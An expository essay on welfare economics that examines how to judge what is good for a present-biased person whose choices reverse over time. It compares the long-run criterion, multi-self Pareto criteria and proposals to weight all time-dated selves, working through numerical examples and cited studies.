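# Choosing the welfare-relevant self when a person's choices conflict

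## When a person's choices conflict

Welfare economics is the study of whether changes, such as a new tax or a lower price, leave people better or worse off. To judge this, an economist has to know what is good for each person, and the standard practice is to infer it from the person's own choices. If Anna orders tea when coffee costs the same, the economist infers that she prefers tea, and then counts tea as better for her than coffee. The inference from choice to preference is called revealed preference. It is appealing because the economist doesn't have to decide which drink is better or measure Anna's pleasure.

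The practice assumes that Anna's preferences are stable and context-independent. According to *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016), neoclassical economists assume this of people in general, and use the satisfaction of those preferences as their main standard of what is good. "Context-independent" means that Anna's ranking of two drinks does not change with features of the situation that make no difference to what she ends up drinking, such as the hour at which the waiter asks. Without some such assumption, the method fails. If Anna orders tea on Monday for Friday's breakfast, then on Friday sends it back and asks for coffee, her Monday choice implies that tea on Friday is better for her and her Friday choice implies that coffee is. No single ranking fits both choices, so they give an economist conflicting answers about whether a café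 harms Anna when it stops serving coffee.

A reversal may have an innocent explanation. Perhaps Anna slept badly on Thursday and needed the caffeine. Her choices would then be consistent, because on Monday she would have agreed that a bad night calls for coffee. They conflict when the reversal is predictable and no new information explains it.

Economists long modelled patience in a way that ruled out such reversals in choices over time. In the exponential model, which Frank Ramsey and Paul Samuelson developed in 1928 and 1937, a person multiplies the utility (benefit) of something t periods away by δ^t, where δ is at most 1. Each further period of waiting therefore reduces its value by the same proportion. Bringing two future options a week closer multiplies their values by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same and the person chooses on Friday what she planned on Monday. In their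 survey *Intertemporal Choice*, Ericson and Laibson (2018) count the model's single welfare criterion among its attractions, but judge that the model does not describe behaviour accurately.

### The snack experiment

In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered free snacks to employees at banks, insurance companies, shops, a hospital and a university in Amsterdam. The employees could choose from apples, bananas, crisps, borrelnoten (a Dutch nut snack), Mars bars and Snickers bars. They each named the snack they wanted in a week's time, and weren't told they would get to choose again. A week later the experimenters came back with plenty of every snack and asked the employees what they wanted right away. Many felt they ought to take the snack they had first named, so the experimenters told them they could have anything and showed them a list of names with no choices on it to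 prove that nobody was checking.

Of the 200 people in the analysis, 51% picked an unhealthy snack (chocolate, crisps or nuts) over fruit when choosing a week ahead, and 83% did so on the day. About 70 of the 99 people who had first chosen fruit switched to an unhealthy snack, while about five of the other 101 switched to fruit. If people had been careless or indifferent, the switches in the two directions would have roughly cancelled out.

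Read and van Leeuwen designed the experiment around hunger. They scheduled each visit either just after lunch or late in the afternoon, with fifty people in each of the four combinations. Someone who chooses on a full stomach for a time when they will be hungry may fail to imagine the hunger. But the reversal also appeared when both visits were at the same time of day. The unhealthy share rose from 26% to 70% among people who chose after lunch both times, and from 78% to 92% among those who chose late in the afternoon both times. These people could have predicted their later appetite from their current one. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette.

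People's hunger when they planned also affected their advance choices. Of those choosing a snack to eat after lunch, 26% chose an unhealthy one if they planned after lunch, compared with 44% if they planned while hungry. The planners' tastes were not settled either, which is a reason for caution about treating the advance choice as the considered one.

Ericson and Laibson point out that a person can reverse her choice without changing her preferences. Suppose she finds it unpleasant to refuse a chocolate bar that is in front of her. One day she chooses fruit, believing the choice is final, but a week later she finds the chocolate in front of her and takes it. On both days she could rank eating fruit with no chocolate in sight first, eating the chocolate second, and eating fruit while looking at the chocolate last. Ericson and Laibson expect that both this kind of temptation and real changes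 in ranking affect human behaviour, but they leave open how much each contributes.

### The β and δ model

The usual way to model a real change of ranking adds one number to the exponential model. Phelps and Pollak used the formula in 1968 to describe how one generation weighs the interests of later ones, and Laibson's work in the 1990s established it in economics as a model of a single person. At date t she values her present and future consumption at

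U_t = u(c_t) + β Σ δ^(k−t) u(c_k),

where the sum runs over all later periods k and u(c_k) is the utility she gets in period k from what she consumes then. As before, δ discounts each further period. The new parameter β, which is at most 1, discounts everything after the present once more, and only once, since it carries no exponent. With β equal to 1 the formula collapses into the exponential model. With β below 1 the person has present bias: she gives extra weight to what happens now over everything later, so that she can reverse her plans when the moment comes. If β is 0.6 and δ is 1, her weights on successive periods are 1, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and so on. The whole drop falls between now and the next period, and between any two future periods she is perfectly patient.

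Read and van Leeuwen illustrate the mechanism with invented numbers for a virtue and a vice, applied here to fruit and chocolate. Fruit yields 25 units of utility when she eats it and 200 in the period after, chocolate yields 100 in each period, β is 0.5 and δ is 1. When she chooses what to eat now, fruit is worth 25 + 0.5 × 200 = 125 and chocolate is worth 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 150. When she chooses what to eat later, β applies to the utility from both periods, so chocolate loses the advantage of being immediate. Fruit is then worth 0.5 × 225 = 112.5 and chocolate 0.5 × 200 = 100.

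Ericson and Laibson prefer to call the wider family of such models "present-focused", because they think calling the behaviour a "bias" prejudges it as a mistake. Their worry is reasonable, but if "present bias" is read as a label for a pattern of weights, the term leaves open whether a person who acts on those weights is making an error.

A present-biased person's behavior depends partly on whether she foresees her own later reversals. A sophisticated person does, while a naive person believes that she will have no present bias from tomorrow on, and so expects her later selves to carry out today's plan. (In this literature, a time-dated self is the person as chooser at one date, and the phrase need not imply several agents in one head.) Economists write β̂ for the β that a person expects to have in future. A fully sophisticated person has β̂ = β, a fully naive person has β̂ = 1, and a partially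 naive person has a β̂ between the two.

Most of the evidence suggests that people are at least partly naive. Ericson and Laibson report an experiment with real work tasks in which Augenblick and Rabin estimated β at about 0.8 and β̂ near 1. They also report a study by Wong in which students foresaw only part of their delay in preparing for an exam. The students predicted that they would start about two and a half days later than was ideal, and then started about two days later than they had predicted.

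A sophisticated planner may look for a commitment device, an arrangement she enters voluntarily that removes or penalises options she may later choose. A naive planner sees no use for one, so the fact that she doesn't use one is poor evidence that she would approve of reversing her plan.

### How firm the evidence is

Present bias is well supported on average for things that people consume or do, but the effect is small for money. *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (the technical name for the β and δ model), by Cheung, Tymula and Wang, pooled 86 studies. It estimated β at 0.750 for non-monetary rewards (95% confidence interval 0.643 to 0.857) and, after a correction for selective reporting, at 0.938 for money (0.905 to 0.972). Money is a poor test of the model because the model discounts utility rather than cash, as O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) stress in *Present Bias*, and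 someone who can borrow or save need not consume a payment on the day it arrives.

Estimates of present bias vary a good deal around the average. *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2019) gathered 220 estimates from experiments of a single design, in which people divide a reward between an earlier and a later date. It found present bias on average, along with modest over-reporting of it. Many of the studies could not rule out a β of 1 (no bias), but those that did found a bias towards the present, not the future.

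O'Donoghue and Rabin add an argument that doesn't rely on experiments. If someone who cares 1% less about tomorrow's utility than today's discounted exponentially, she would give a day one year away 0.99^365, or less than 3%, of the weight she gives today. Nobody discounts next year that heavily. Exponential discounting therefore can't explain noticeable impatience over a single day, but a β slightly below 1 can, without implying absurdly heavy discounting over the long run.

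### Two options, two rankings

A small example shows the problem these reversals pose for judging welfare. A person has β = 0.6 and δ = 1. Option A gives her 10 units of utility in period 2, and option B gives her 15 in period 3. Neither gives her anything in period 1.

| Date of evaluation | Value of A | Value of B | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.6 × 15 = 9 | B |
| Period 2 | 10 | 0.6 × 15 = 9 | A |

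In period 1 both payoffs lie in the future and β reduces them by the same proportion, so she prefers B whatever the value of β. In period 2 option A is immediate and β no longer reduces its value. With these payoffs she switches to A whenever β is below two thirds, because 15β is then less than 10. A β of 0.6 is a somewhat stronger bias than the average that Cheung and colleagues estimate for non-monetary rewards. At 0.75 she would stick with B, but she would still reverse between payoffs of 10 and 13, since 0.75 × 13 is 9.75. If she is naive, she looks forward to B in period 1 and then takes A. If she is sophisticated, she knows in period 1 that she will take A unless something stops her, and she already disapproves of that choice.

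Ericson and Laibson describe an everyday counterpart in which someone intends to pay into a retirement plan next month, but spends the money when the month arrives. They write that "revealed preference has no obvious answer" as to which choice makes her better off.

A welfare criterion is a rule that uses a person's choices, and sometimes other evidence, to rank outcomes by how good they are for her. Here, a criterion could rank B above A, rank A above B, or leave the two unranked. Anyone who proposes one needs a reason for that result, and the two choices alone do not provide it, because she made both of them and knew the payoffs each time. Infante and colleagues make a parallel point about how hunger shifted the snack plans in Amsterdam. They grant that it seems irrational for what a person wants to eat in a week's time to depend on the hour at which she is asked, but this does not settle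 whether the apple or the Mars bar is the more rational choice.

Calling B better because 15 is more than 10 gives periods 2 and 3 equal weight. This amounts to setting β to 1, and whether to do so is part of the dispute. Outside textbook examples, economists also typically estimate numbers like the 10 and the 15 from people's choices, together with β, rather than measuring pleasure independently. O'Donoghue and Rabin, who favour a particular criterion, concede that welfare analysis becomes "tricky" when a person has several sets of preferences that an economist could use. They advise economists to state their assumption about welfare openly and check whether the conclusion holds under others.

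Even if B really is better for her, it does not follow that a government or an employer may remove A in period 2. That also depends on how much they can know about her and on how far her own affairs are hers to run. Infante and colleagues set the question of paternalism aside because one can ask what is good for a person without presupposing that anyone should impose it. They cite the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who is willing to measure welfare by the preferences people would have had if they had reasoned correctly, but has serious reservations about nudges (changes in the way someone presents options, meant to steer the choice) as a policy tool. Governments also nudge people to drop less litter and to pay their taxes on time, and the case for doing so rests on the benefit to the public, regardless of what is best for the people they steer.

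## Judging welfare by long-run preferences

Economists who work with the β and δ model usually side with the plan, and so rank B above A. They judge welfare by the person's preferences with present bias removed, that is with β set to 1. This rule, the long-run criterion, had become standard practice in the field by the time of Bernheim and Rangel (2005), in *Behavioral Public Economics*. It values a stream of consumption at

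W = Σ δ^k u(c_k),

where the sum runs over all periods k. The utilities and δ stay as they were. With δ equal to 1, B is worth 15 and A is worth 10, so the person loses 5 units by taking A, although by her own valuation in period 2 she gains 1.

The long-run criterion allows people to be impatient. If β were 1 and δ were 0.6, she would still take A in period 2, since 0.6 × 15 is 9. But she would also have planned to take it, and the criterion would rank A first. Taking A counts as a loss only if β causes the choice, so an economist has to estimate β and δ separately.

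Separating β from δ takes two kinds of choice. Choices between now and later reflect both parameters, while choices between two future dates mainly reflect δ. O'Donoghue and Rabin give the example of households that borrow on credit cards while saving for retirement. The borrowing depends heavily on β and the retirement saving mostly on δ. Economists have also separated the two parameters by studying job seekers, whose daily search effort depends heavily on β and whose lowest acceptable wage depends mostly on δ.

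O'Donoghue and Rabin also warn about monthly data. A month's spending may be the sum of thirty daily decisions, each with a small present bias. An economist who treats the month as a single decision will estimate very strong impatience, which would be a poor guide to how the person trades utility now against utility a month from now. Overestimating the bias would also lead the economist to overestimate the welfare loss under the long-run criterion.

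### Three versions of the criterion

Economists use phrases such as "time-zero utility" for several different standards, as Caliendo and Findley (2014), in *Commitment and Welfare*, point out. Some mean the preferences of the actual first self, the person at the first date in the model, present bias included. Others imagine a self who exists before the first date. O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), add a fictitious period 0 in which the person has no decision to make and weights all later periods equally, since they assume a δ of 1. A third group leaves selves out of it and simply applies exponential discounting at δ. (Caliendo and Findley note that the phrase can even refer to someone who doesn't discount at all, which would override δ as well as β.)

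The fictitious self and exponential discounting always produce the same ranking. The fictitious self is in period 0, before any payoff arrives, so β reduces every payoff by the same proportion and leaves their order unchanged. The actual first self can rank the options differently if one of them has a payoff in period 1. Suppose A and B both pay one period earlier than in the original example, so that A pays 10 in period 1 and B pays 15 in period 2. With β at 0.6, the first self values A at 10 and B at 9, and so prefers A, while the fictitious self still prefers B. In the original example, neither option pays anything in period 1, so all three favour B.

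For long-term saving the difference hardly matters. Caliendo and Findley report that, with many periods and typical values of β, the first self's savings plan is virtually indistinguishable from the plan with β set to 1. This is because the first self's bias favours only the first period, which is a small part of a long life. Suppose a person divides a fixed sum over her life, with no interest, a δ of 1, a β of 0.6 and logarithmic utility (each extra 1% of consumption is worth the same to her however much she has). Under the long-run criterion, equal shares are best. If her life has three periods, the first self would take 45% for period 1 rather than 33%, and leave 27% for each of the others. If it has 55 one-year periods, she would take 3.0% in the first year rather than 1.8%, and every later year would get only about 1% less than an equal share.

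### Why defenders side with the plan

In 1999 O'Donoghue and Rabin chose the long-run perspective because economists mostly use present bias to describe self-control problems, in which people pursue immediate gratification day after day. They describe this perspective as how someone would now want to behave in the future if she were fully informed.

Their other reason is practical. An economist could instead call an outcome better only when no time-dated self objects, but O'Donoghue and Rabin think this rule is too strict, because a single self could then block a ranking that virtually all the others support. The long-run criterion assigns a number to every stream of consumption, so economists can use it to compare any two streams and measure the size of a loss. By 2015 O'Donoghue and Rabin were conjecturing that economists would come to see it as the "best single criterion", and they observed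 that it often leads to the same conclusions as requiring agreement among selves. That overlap is reassuring, but it doesn't help with A and B, where the self in period 2 dissents.

Some economists go further and regard the extra weight on the present as an error. In his 1991 account of procrastination, George Akerlof treats it as a kind of illusion, in which today's costs are salient and seem larger than they are in the person's true preferences. According to Bernheim and Rangel, many advocates of the β and δ model favour a similar view. If this view is right, the self who takes A in period 2 has misjudged her own interests, and overruling her deprives her of nothing she has reason to want.

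Choices alone cannot show that judging welfare by long-run preferences is right. Bernheim and Rangel point out that an economist can always explain a set of choices without treating any of them as mistakes, by assuming that the person's tastes depend closely enough on the context. Someone who wants to call present bias an error therefore needs other evidence, for instance about how the brain weighs immediate rewards.

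### Counting the selves who agree

Bernheim and Rangel's 2005 paper also gives an argument for the long-run criterion that doesn't depend on present bias being an error. For any two neighbouring periods far in the future, a person makes the same trade-off at every date except the one when the first period becomes the present. If an economist combines the preferences of all the person's selves, the self who disagrees has less and less influence as the number of selves grows. Bernheim and Rangel report a proof that, over a long enough horizon, a large class of reasonable ways of combining the selves comes close to the long-run criterion.

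They make a similar argument about moods. Suppose someone is usually in a "cold" state but occasionally enters a "hot" one, in which she wants a drug she otherwise wants to avoid. If the hot states are brief, she spends most of her life in the cold state, so an economist who weights her preferences by how long she holds them would judge her welfare mainly by the cold ones. But her cold preferences still don't predict what she does, because a decision made in a brief hot state can have consequences that last for years.

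The result depends on which selves are counted. In the example of A and B, the period 1 self favours B and the period 2 self favours A, so counting votes gives a tie. Adding up their valuations puts B ahead, 18 to 16. If B's payoff were 13 instead of 15, each self would value B at 7.8, for a total of 15.6, and A would win with 16. But one more planning period before the choice would add a self who values A at 6 and B at 7.8. The totals would then be 22 for A and 23.4 for B, so B would win. The payoffs and the strength of her bias would be the same. She would only have longer to look forward to the choice, and it is hard to see why that should make B better for her.

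Selves who live after both payoffs can strengthen the majority only if the economist assumes a preference between A and B for them, because a self in the β and δ formula values only the present and the future. Caliendo and Findley report that Bernheim and Rangel themselves later objected to such assumptions, arguing that there is no solid basis for any particular view of how people weigh their past consumption.

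A more basic difficulty is that holding a preference for longer doesn't make it better informed. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) gives arguments for both the advance choice and the choice on the day. The advance choice may be the better guide because distance keeps the person clear of whatever causes lapses of self-control. The choice on the day may be better because a reward is "properly appreciated only in the moment" and people intellectualise it too much from a distance. Bernheim and Rangel think the pattern of choices can't resolve the dispute. Their framework keeps both choices as evidence unless someone gives a reason for dropping one, although they think refinements of it can support the judgements behind the long-run criterion.

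Suppose a patient always tells her dentist a week ahead that she will do without an anaesthetic, and always asks for one when the drilling starts. An economist who attributed the reversal to a low β would favour her original plan. Most people would give her the anaesthetic, assuming that she judges the pain best when she feels it, and would put little weight on the many earlier days when she thought she could manage without it.

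It is unclear how far this applies to ordinary temptation. The Amsterdam snack choices give some support to each side, because hunger affected people's plans but misjudged hunger could not explain all the reversals.

### Why an earlier self should decide

The economic theorists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer object to judging welfare by the first self's preferences because that self no longer exists when the standard applies. In a 2004 passage that Caliendo and Findley quote, they complain that this standard has the planner "forever guarding the perceived interests of the nonexistent former selves". By period 2, the self who planned to take B is gone, and the current self wants A.

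Their objection fits their wider view of welfare, quoted by Bernheim and Rangel, that revealed preference theory "defines the interest of people to be what they do". Their own model of temptation fits a person who takes the chocolate only because she finds refusing unpleasant, and whose preferences never change. She has no former self to protect, and setting β to 1 would misdescribe what she wants.

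If her preferences really do change, the objection is weaker than it seems. In period 1 she would choose B if the choice were binding, and that choice is also part of her behavior. The period-2 self doesn't last either. In period 3 she is replaced by a self who gets 15 units under B and nothing under A. A planner who always deferred to the current self would therefore protect the period-2 self, who will soon be gone, at the expense of the self who replaces her.

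Ariel Rubinstein raised a related question in 2006 when he asked why the first self's utility should be the basis for welfare. He was describing a criticism that people make of behavioural economics, and Caliendo and Findley add that he does not share it. Rasmusen (2008), in *Internalities and Paternalism*, offers the reply that the earlier self has authority because she chooses before the decision becomes a present one. Her authority comes from her distance from the temptation rather than from coming first. Rasmusen finds this reasonable, but notes that it amounts to calling the later self's taste for the present illegitimate, which economists do not ordinarily say about tastes.

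The reply also works better for some versions of the criterion than for others. The fictitious self is at a distance from every period, so she can't be accused of favouring the first. But Caliendo and Findley prefer the actual first self because a real person held her plan, whereas exponential discounting over a whole life "was never the goal of any of the selves". A defender can appeal to a real person with a bias of her own, or to an unbiased standard that no real person holds over her whole life. The second seems easier to defend, since every real self agrees with the standard about periods still in her future.

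Rasmusen also objects that the long-run criterion neglects the self who lives with the consequences. In his example, smoking brings 1 unit of pleasure now and α units of harm in the next period. The smoker smokes if α is below 1/(βδ), but her earlier self would approve only if α is below 1/δ. With β at 0.6 and δ at 0.9, the two selves disagree when the harm is between 1.11 and 1.85. If β is 1, they never disagree, however little she cares about the future. If δ is then 0.5, she would accept 1.9 units of harm for 1 unit of pleasure, and the long-run criterion would approve, although her later self loses almost twice what she gained.

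Caliendo and Findley try to answer the charge of arbitrariness by showing that later selves also benefit from the first self's plan. They simulate the savings of a naive person from age 25 to age 80, with an interest rate of 1% and an income that falls by 60% after forty years of work. She applies a discount factor of 1/(1 + 0.035τ) to a delay of τ years, a smooth curve rather than the single step of the β and δ model. She keeps revising her plan and so saves less than she first intended.

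For every age, Caliendo and Findley calculate the savings path she would choose for her whole life if she could rewrite the past. Her actual path gives her less utility than that ideal, and they calculate how much of the gap her original plan would have closed. By construction, the plan closes 100% of the gap at age 25. At the age when it helps least, it closes 23% if she discounts the past as she does the future, 30% if she gives the past full weight, and 6% if she gives it none.

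The plan helps even the selves who would abandon it. At 50 she would like to spend more from then on, but she also wishes she had spent less when she was young, and the original plan would have left her with more savings. This is a good reply to the claim that the first self gains at the later selves' expense. But it applies only to two savings paths under one set of assumptions, and it does not give the first self authority in cases like A and B, where a later self would lose by her own standard. Caliendo and Findley also accept that they don't know whether this kind of discounting is the right model of people's preferences.

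### How the loss depends on the standard

Two examples from *Doing It Now or Later* show how much the choice of standard can matter. In both, a cinema shows a better film each Saturday for four weeks, and the films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 units. In the first example, a person must miss one film to write a report, whose reward comes later and is the same whenever she writes it. In the second, she has a coupon for one film and can't afford another. β is 0.5 and δ is 1.

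By the long-run criterion, she should write the report in week 1 and save the coupon for week 4. If she is naive, she puts off the report every week, expecting to write it the next, and misses the best film. If she is sophisticated, she sees that she would otherwise delay until the end, so she writes it in week 2. With the coupon, she does worse if she is sophisticated. If she is naive, she plans to wait for the best film but gives in and uses the coupon in week 3. If she is sophisticated, she foresees that she would give in in week 3, and that this would lead her to settle for the film worth 5 in week 2, so she takes the film worth 3 in week 1.

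The table compares the value of each outcome with that of the best one under the long-run criterion. The last column makes the same comparison using the preferences of her first self, who values a unit in any later week half as much as a unit now.

| Person and task | What she does | Long-run criterion | First self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, report | Misses the 13 film, not the 3 | Loses 10 | Loses 3.5 |
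| Sophisticated, report | Misses the 5 film, not the 3 | Loses 2 | Gains 0.5 |
| Naive, coupon | Sees the 8 film, not the 13 | Loses 5 | Loses 2.5 |
| Sophisticated, coupon | Sees the 3 film, not the 13 | Loses 10 | Loses 3.5 |

For the naive person with the coupon, the smaller loss is only a difference in units, because both films lie in the future and the first self halves the value of each. The two standards differ in substance on the sophisticated person with the report. Her first self is glad to watch a film now and miss a slightly better one next week, but by the long-run criterion the delay is a mistake. A third standard, the preferences of the self who makes the choice, would turn the loss of the naive person with the coupon into a gain. In week 3 she values the film in front of her at 8 and next week's at 6.5, so she gains 1.5.

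A weak bias can cause a large loss. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that when costs are immediate and there are enough periods, a naive person with any β below 1 can lose as much as the payoffs allow, because many small delays add up. A sophisticated person's loss shrinks to zero as β approaches 1. When rewards are immediate, these results are reversed, because the sophisticated person gives in earlier and earlier.

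Suppose β is 0.99 and the cost of a task grows by 1% with every day's delay. Each morning the naive person compares a cost of 1 today with a discounted cost of 0.99 × 1.01, or 0.9999, tomorrow. She puts the task off because she thinks waiting will save her about a hundredth of 1% of the cost. After a hundred days the task costs her 2.7 times as much as it did at the start, so her loss under the long-run criterion is 1.7 times the original cost. Her first self would put the loss at almost the same amount, because she discounts the final cost by only 1%.

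## Counting the preferences of every period

The long-run criterion ranks B above A even though the self in period 2 prefers A. The multi-self Pareto criterion is stricter. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off, and this criterion applies the same test to one person's selves at different times. One outcome is better than another only if at least one self ranks it higher and none ranks it lower.

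To apply the criterion, an economist values each option from the standpoint of every period and checks whether the self in any period would object. The table shows the results for A, which gives 10 units in period 2, and for three versions of B, which give 1, 15 or 17 units in period 3. As before, β is 0.6 and δ is 1. Each self ignores whatever happened before her own period.

| Self | A | B pays 1 | B pays 15 | B pays 17 |
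|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 6 | 0.6 | 9 | 10.2 |
| Period 2 | 10 | 0.6 | 9 | 10.2 |
| Period 3 | 0 | 1 | 15 | 17 |

With the original payoff of 15, the selves in periods 1 and 3 favour B and the self in period 2 favours A, so the Pareto criterion does not rank the options. If B's payoff is 17, all three selves favour B and the criterion ranks it first. The period-2 self favours B only when its payoff exceeds 10/0.6, or about 16.7, whereas the long-run criterion ranks B first at any payoff above 10. The person reverses her choice exactly when B's payoff is between 10 and 16.7, so the Pareto criterion gives no ranking in the cases that made a welfare criterion necessary.

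### How unanimity relates to the long-run criterion

The Pareto and long-run criteria never rank two options in opposite ways if selves ignore the past. Kang (2015), in *Welfare criteria for quasi-hyperbolic time preferences*, showed that efficiency by the Pareto criterion implies efficiency by the long-run criterion. Kang and Wang (2019), in *Pareto criterion and long-term perspective criterion under myopic discounting*, extended the result to a wider family of preferences and concluded that Pareto-improving policies also do better by the long-run criterion. "Efficiency" here has to mean improvement over another option. If A and B are the only options, A passes the Pareto test in the sense that the selves don't all prefer B, but the long-run criterion still ranks A below B.

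The result holds because the long-run criterion is itself a weighted sum of the selves' valuations. If U_t is the valuation of the self in period t, then, apart from a constant factor,

W = U_1 + αU_2 + α²U_3 + …, where α = (1 − β)δ.

In the example, the weights are 1, 0.4 and 0.16. Option A scores 6 + 0.4 × 10 + 0 = 10, and B scores 9 + 0.4 × 9 + 0.16 × 15 = 15. These scores equal the options' payoffs without any discounting. Because every weight is positive, a change that benefits some selves and harms none must raise the total. But the total can also rise when one self loses. Moving from A to B, the period-1 self gains 3 units, the period-2 self loses 1 and the period-3 self gains 15. The weighted gain is 3 − 0.4 + 2.4 = 5.

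### Plans that every self would accept

A self is less likely to veto a plan if the same choice comes up repeatedly. Caliendo and Findley show this with a tree that bears one fruit each period until shortly before it dies. A person can eat each fruit unripe or leave it for one period to ripen, after which it rots. Before the first fruit appears, she wants to let them all ripen. But she is sophisticated and can't bind her later selves, so she expects to eat every fruit unripe, and does. Caliendo and Findley ask whether all her selves would prefer the original plan.

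Suppose an unripe fruit is worth 10 and a ripe one 15, as in the choice between A and B. If the tree bears one fruit, the first self to face the choice objects to the plan to wait, because waiting is worth only 0.6 × 15 = 9 to her, so the Pareto criterion does not rank the two options. If the tree bears two, she still loses 1 unit on her own fruit, but the plan also makes the next self wait, which she values at 0.6 × 5 = 3. She gains 2 units overall, and all the later selves prefer the plan as well, so it is a Pareto improvement.

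Caliendo and Findley prove that the plan never passes the test with two periods, can pass with three or more, and always passes if the tree lives forever. If ripening doubles the value of the fruit, the plan needs three periods to pass when β is 0.4 and eleven when β is 0.1. If ripening adds only a third, it needs six and 29, respectively. In their other main example, a person divides a cake over several periods, and the plan needs four to nine periods to pass, depending on β and on how much her selves care about the past. In *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, Shefrin (2025) reports a related result. Under hyperbolic discounting, in which impatience falls smoothly with delay, some other plan is better from every self's standpoint than the one a sophisticated person can rely on herself to follow.

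These results help to answer the charge that the first self's plan sacrifices later selves, but they only compare the full plan with having no restraint. With two fruits, the period-1 self would most like to eat hers now and have the next self wait, which is worth 10 + 9 = 19 to her, compared with 18 under the plan. The Pareto criterion therefore doesn't rank the full plan above one that exempts her, and it gives no reason to hold her to the plan today if she could be the only exception.

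### What later selves want for the past

The table also shows the criterion failing in an easy case. When B pays 1, the selves in periods 1 and 2 strongly prefer A, but the self in period 3 vetoes it because A's payoff is already in the past. Setting β to 1 doesn't remove the veto, since the period 3 self would still value A at 0 and B at 1.

An outcome is Pareto optimal if no alternative benefits one self without harming another. If selves ignore the past, consuming everything in the last period is always Pareto optimal, because any change would take something from the last self. The Pareto criterion therefore can't rule out fifty years of privation followed by one lavish year, even for someone with no present bias.

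The β and δ formula doesn't specify what a self wants for her past, and choices can't reveal it because nobody can choose her past. Caplin and Leahy (2000), in *The Social Discount Rate*, point out that the selves of an exponential discounter agree about the whole of life only if each cares more about the past than the present. At a discount factor of 0.9 a year, a thirty-year-old would have to care roughly seventeen times as much about an apple she ate at three as about one she eats today. Caplin and Leahy find it more plausible that people discount the past too. Most people would rather have finished an unpleasant task last week than face it this evening, and people forget past pleasures just as they may not live to enjoy future ones.

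One response is to look for conclusions that hold under many assumptions about the past, as Bernheim and Rangel recommend. Caliendo and Findley's fruit-tree results, for example, hold whenever the past gets less weight than the present.

Asheim (2008), in *Procrastination, partial naivete, and behavioral welfare analysis*, instead counts only the selves who still have a choice to make. The choice between A and B is over by period 3, so the period-3 self has no veto. If B yields 1, the other two selves agree on A, and the criterion ranks it first. If B yields 15, they disagree, and the options remain unranked. When preferences are consistent, Asheim's variant gives the usual verdicts, but the ordinary version does not.

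However, the selves whom Asheim leaves out are often the ones who benefit. In his example, a task costs a person 1 unit when she does it and brings her 5 in the next period, with β at 0.5 and δ at 0.8. Doing it now is worth −1 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 5 = 1, while doing it next period is worth 0.5 × 0.8 × (−1 + 0.8 × 5) = 1.2, so she always wants to delay by one period. Suppose she does the task with the same probability in each period until it is done. Every self who still faces the task would prefer a probability of about 72% to certainty, so some delay is better by Asheim's criterion. By the long-run criterion, acting at once is best, because it is worth 3 and each period of delay reduces this by a fifth. Kang's result therefore doesn't carry over to Asheim's variant. The selves who still face the task unanimously prefer some delay, even though it is worse in the long run, and the variant doesn't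 count the self who receives the 5 units.

### The case for a lower discount rate

Caplin and Leahy conclude that a planner who cares about all of a person's selves should discount her future less than she does. Suppose she lives for two periods and has no present bias and a δ of 0.9. Her first self gives the periods weights of 1 and 0.9. If her second self discounts the past at the same rate, it gives them weights of 0.9 and 1. Adding the two selves' weights gives each period a total of 1.9, so the planner doesn't discount. If the second self ignores the past, the totals are 1 and 1.9, and the planner gives the later period almost twice the weight of the earlier one.

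In general, giving later selves any weight lowers the discount rate a planner should use, unless those selves care enough about the past to agree with the first self. Caplin and Leahy call the usual practice, which gives the first self all the weight, the "dictatorship of the present". If selves ignore the past and discount the future by 5% a year, a planner who gives each later self only a twentieth of the first self's weight will not discount at all.

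This also challenges the long-run criterion, which removes β but keeps δ. On Caplin and Leahy's view, the later self of Rasmusen's impatient smoker has a complaint that removing present bias doesn't address.

Caliendo and Findley (2016), in *Dynamic Consistency and Regret*, estimate how much this could matter for retirement saving. They model someone who discounts the future by 2% a year, has no present bias and always follows her savings plan. If she also discounts the past by 2% a year, then at 65 she wishes she had saved about three times as much. A plan that gives all her selves equal weight would have her save twice as much by retirement. Even if she doesn't discount the past at all, she wishes at 65 that she had saved about twice as much.

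These figures depend on an assumption about the past that no savings data can test. It is also easy for the 65-year-old to wish she had saved more, because her younger selves would have had to consume less. If we discount the young self's opinion because she is impatient, we have similar grounds to discount the old self's opinion, since she is indifferent to her youth.

### Weighing one self against another

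A planner who adds up the selves' utilities can always rank A and B, but has to decide how much each self counts. Caplin and Leahy show that weighting the selves equally doesn't treat all periods of life equally. If selves discount the past and the future at the same rate, consumption in the middle of life gets the most weight because it is closest in time, on average, to all the selves. If selves ignore the past, the weight on consumption rises with age.

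The selves' choices can't determine the weights either. With equal weights, A scores 16 and B scores 33 when B pays 15. If an economist multiplied all the period-2 self's valuations by 20, that self would make the same choices, but A would now have the higher total, 206 to B's 204.

Economists face the same problem when they compare different people. If a policy helps Anna and harms Ben, their choices can show that she wants it and he doesn't, but not whether her gain is bigger than his loss. The model gives all of a person's selves the same utility function, which makes their payoffs comparable but doesn't settle how much each self's opinion of those payoffs should count. Caplin and Leahy accept that precise weights require a common scale of utility, though they think rejecting dictatorship is enough to justify some shift towards the future.

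It is also unclear what the sum measures, and Caplin and Leahy describe two interpretations. If a self's valuation is the pleasure she feels, including pleasure from anticipation and memory, the sum counts a holiday several times because she enjoys it several times. If she enjoys the holiday only while she is on it, the selves' valuations are opinions about how to spread consumption over her life, and the planner averages them.

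Galperti and Strulovici (2013), in *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, suggest that a present-biased self may already take enough account of the other selves. They argue that a forward-looking person cares about her overall well-being at each later date, including how she will feel then about her future. They show that the β and δ formula describes such a person. In the example, the period-1 self values B at 0.6 times the well-being of the period-2 self plus 0.24 times that of the period-3 self, or 0.6 × 9 + 0.24 × 15 = 9. An exponential discounter directly counts only the next self's well-being. They therefore suggest that the first self's preference, including its present bias, may be a more reasonable criterion than exponential discounting at δ.

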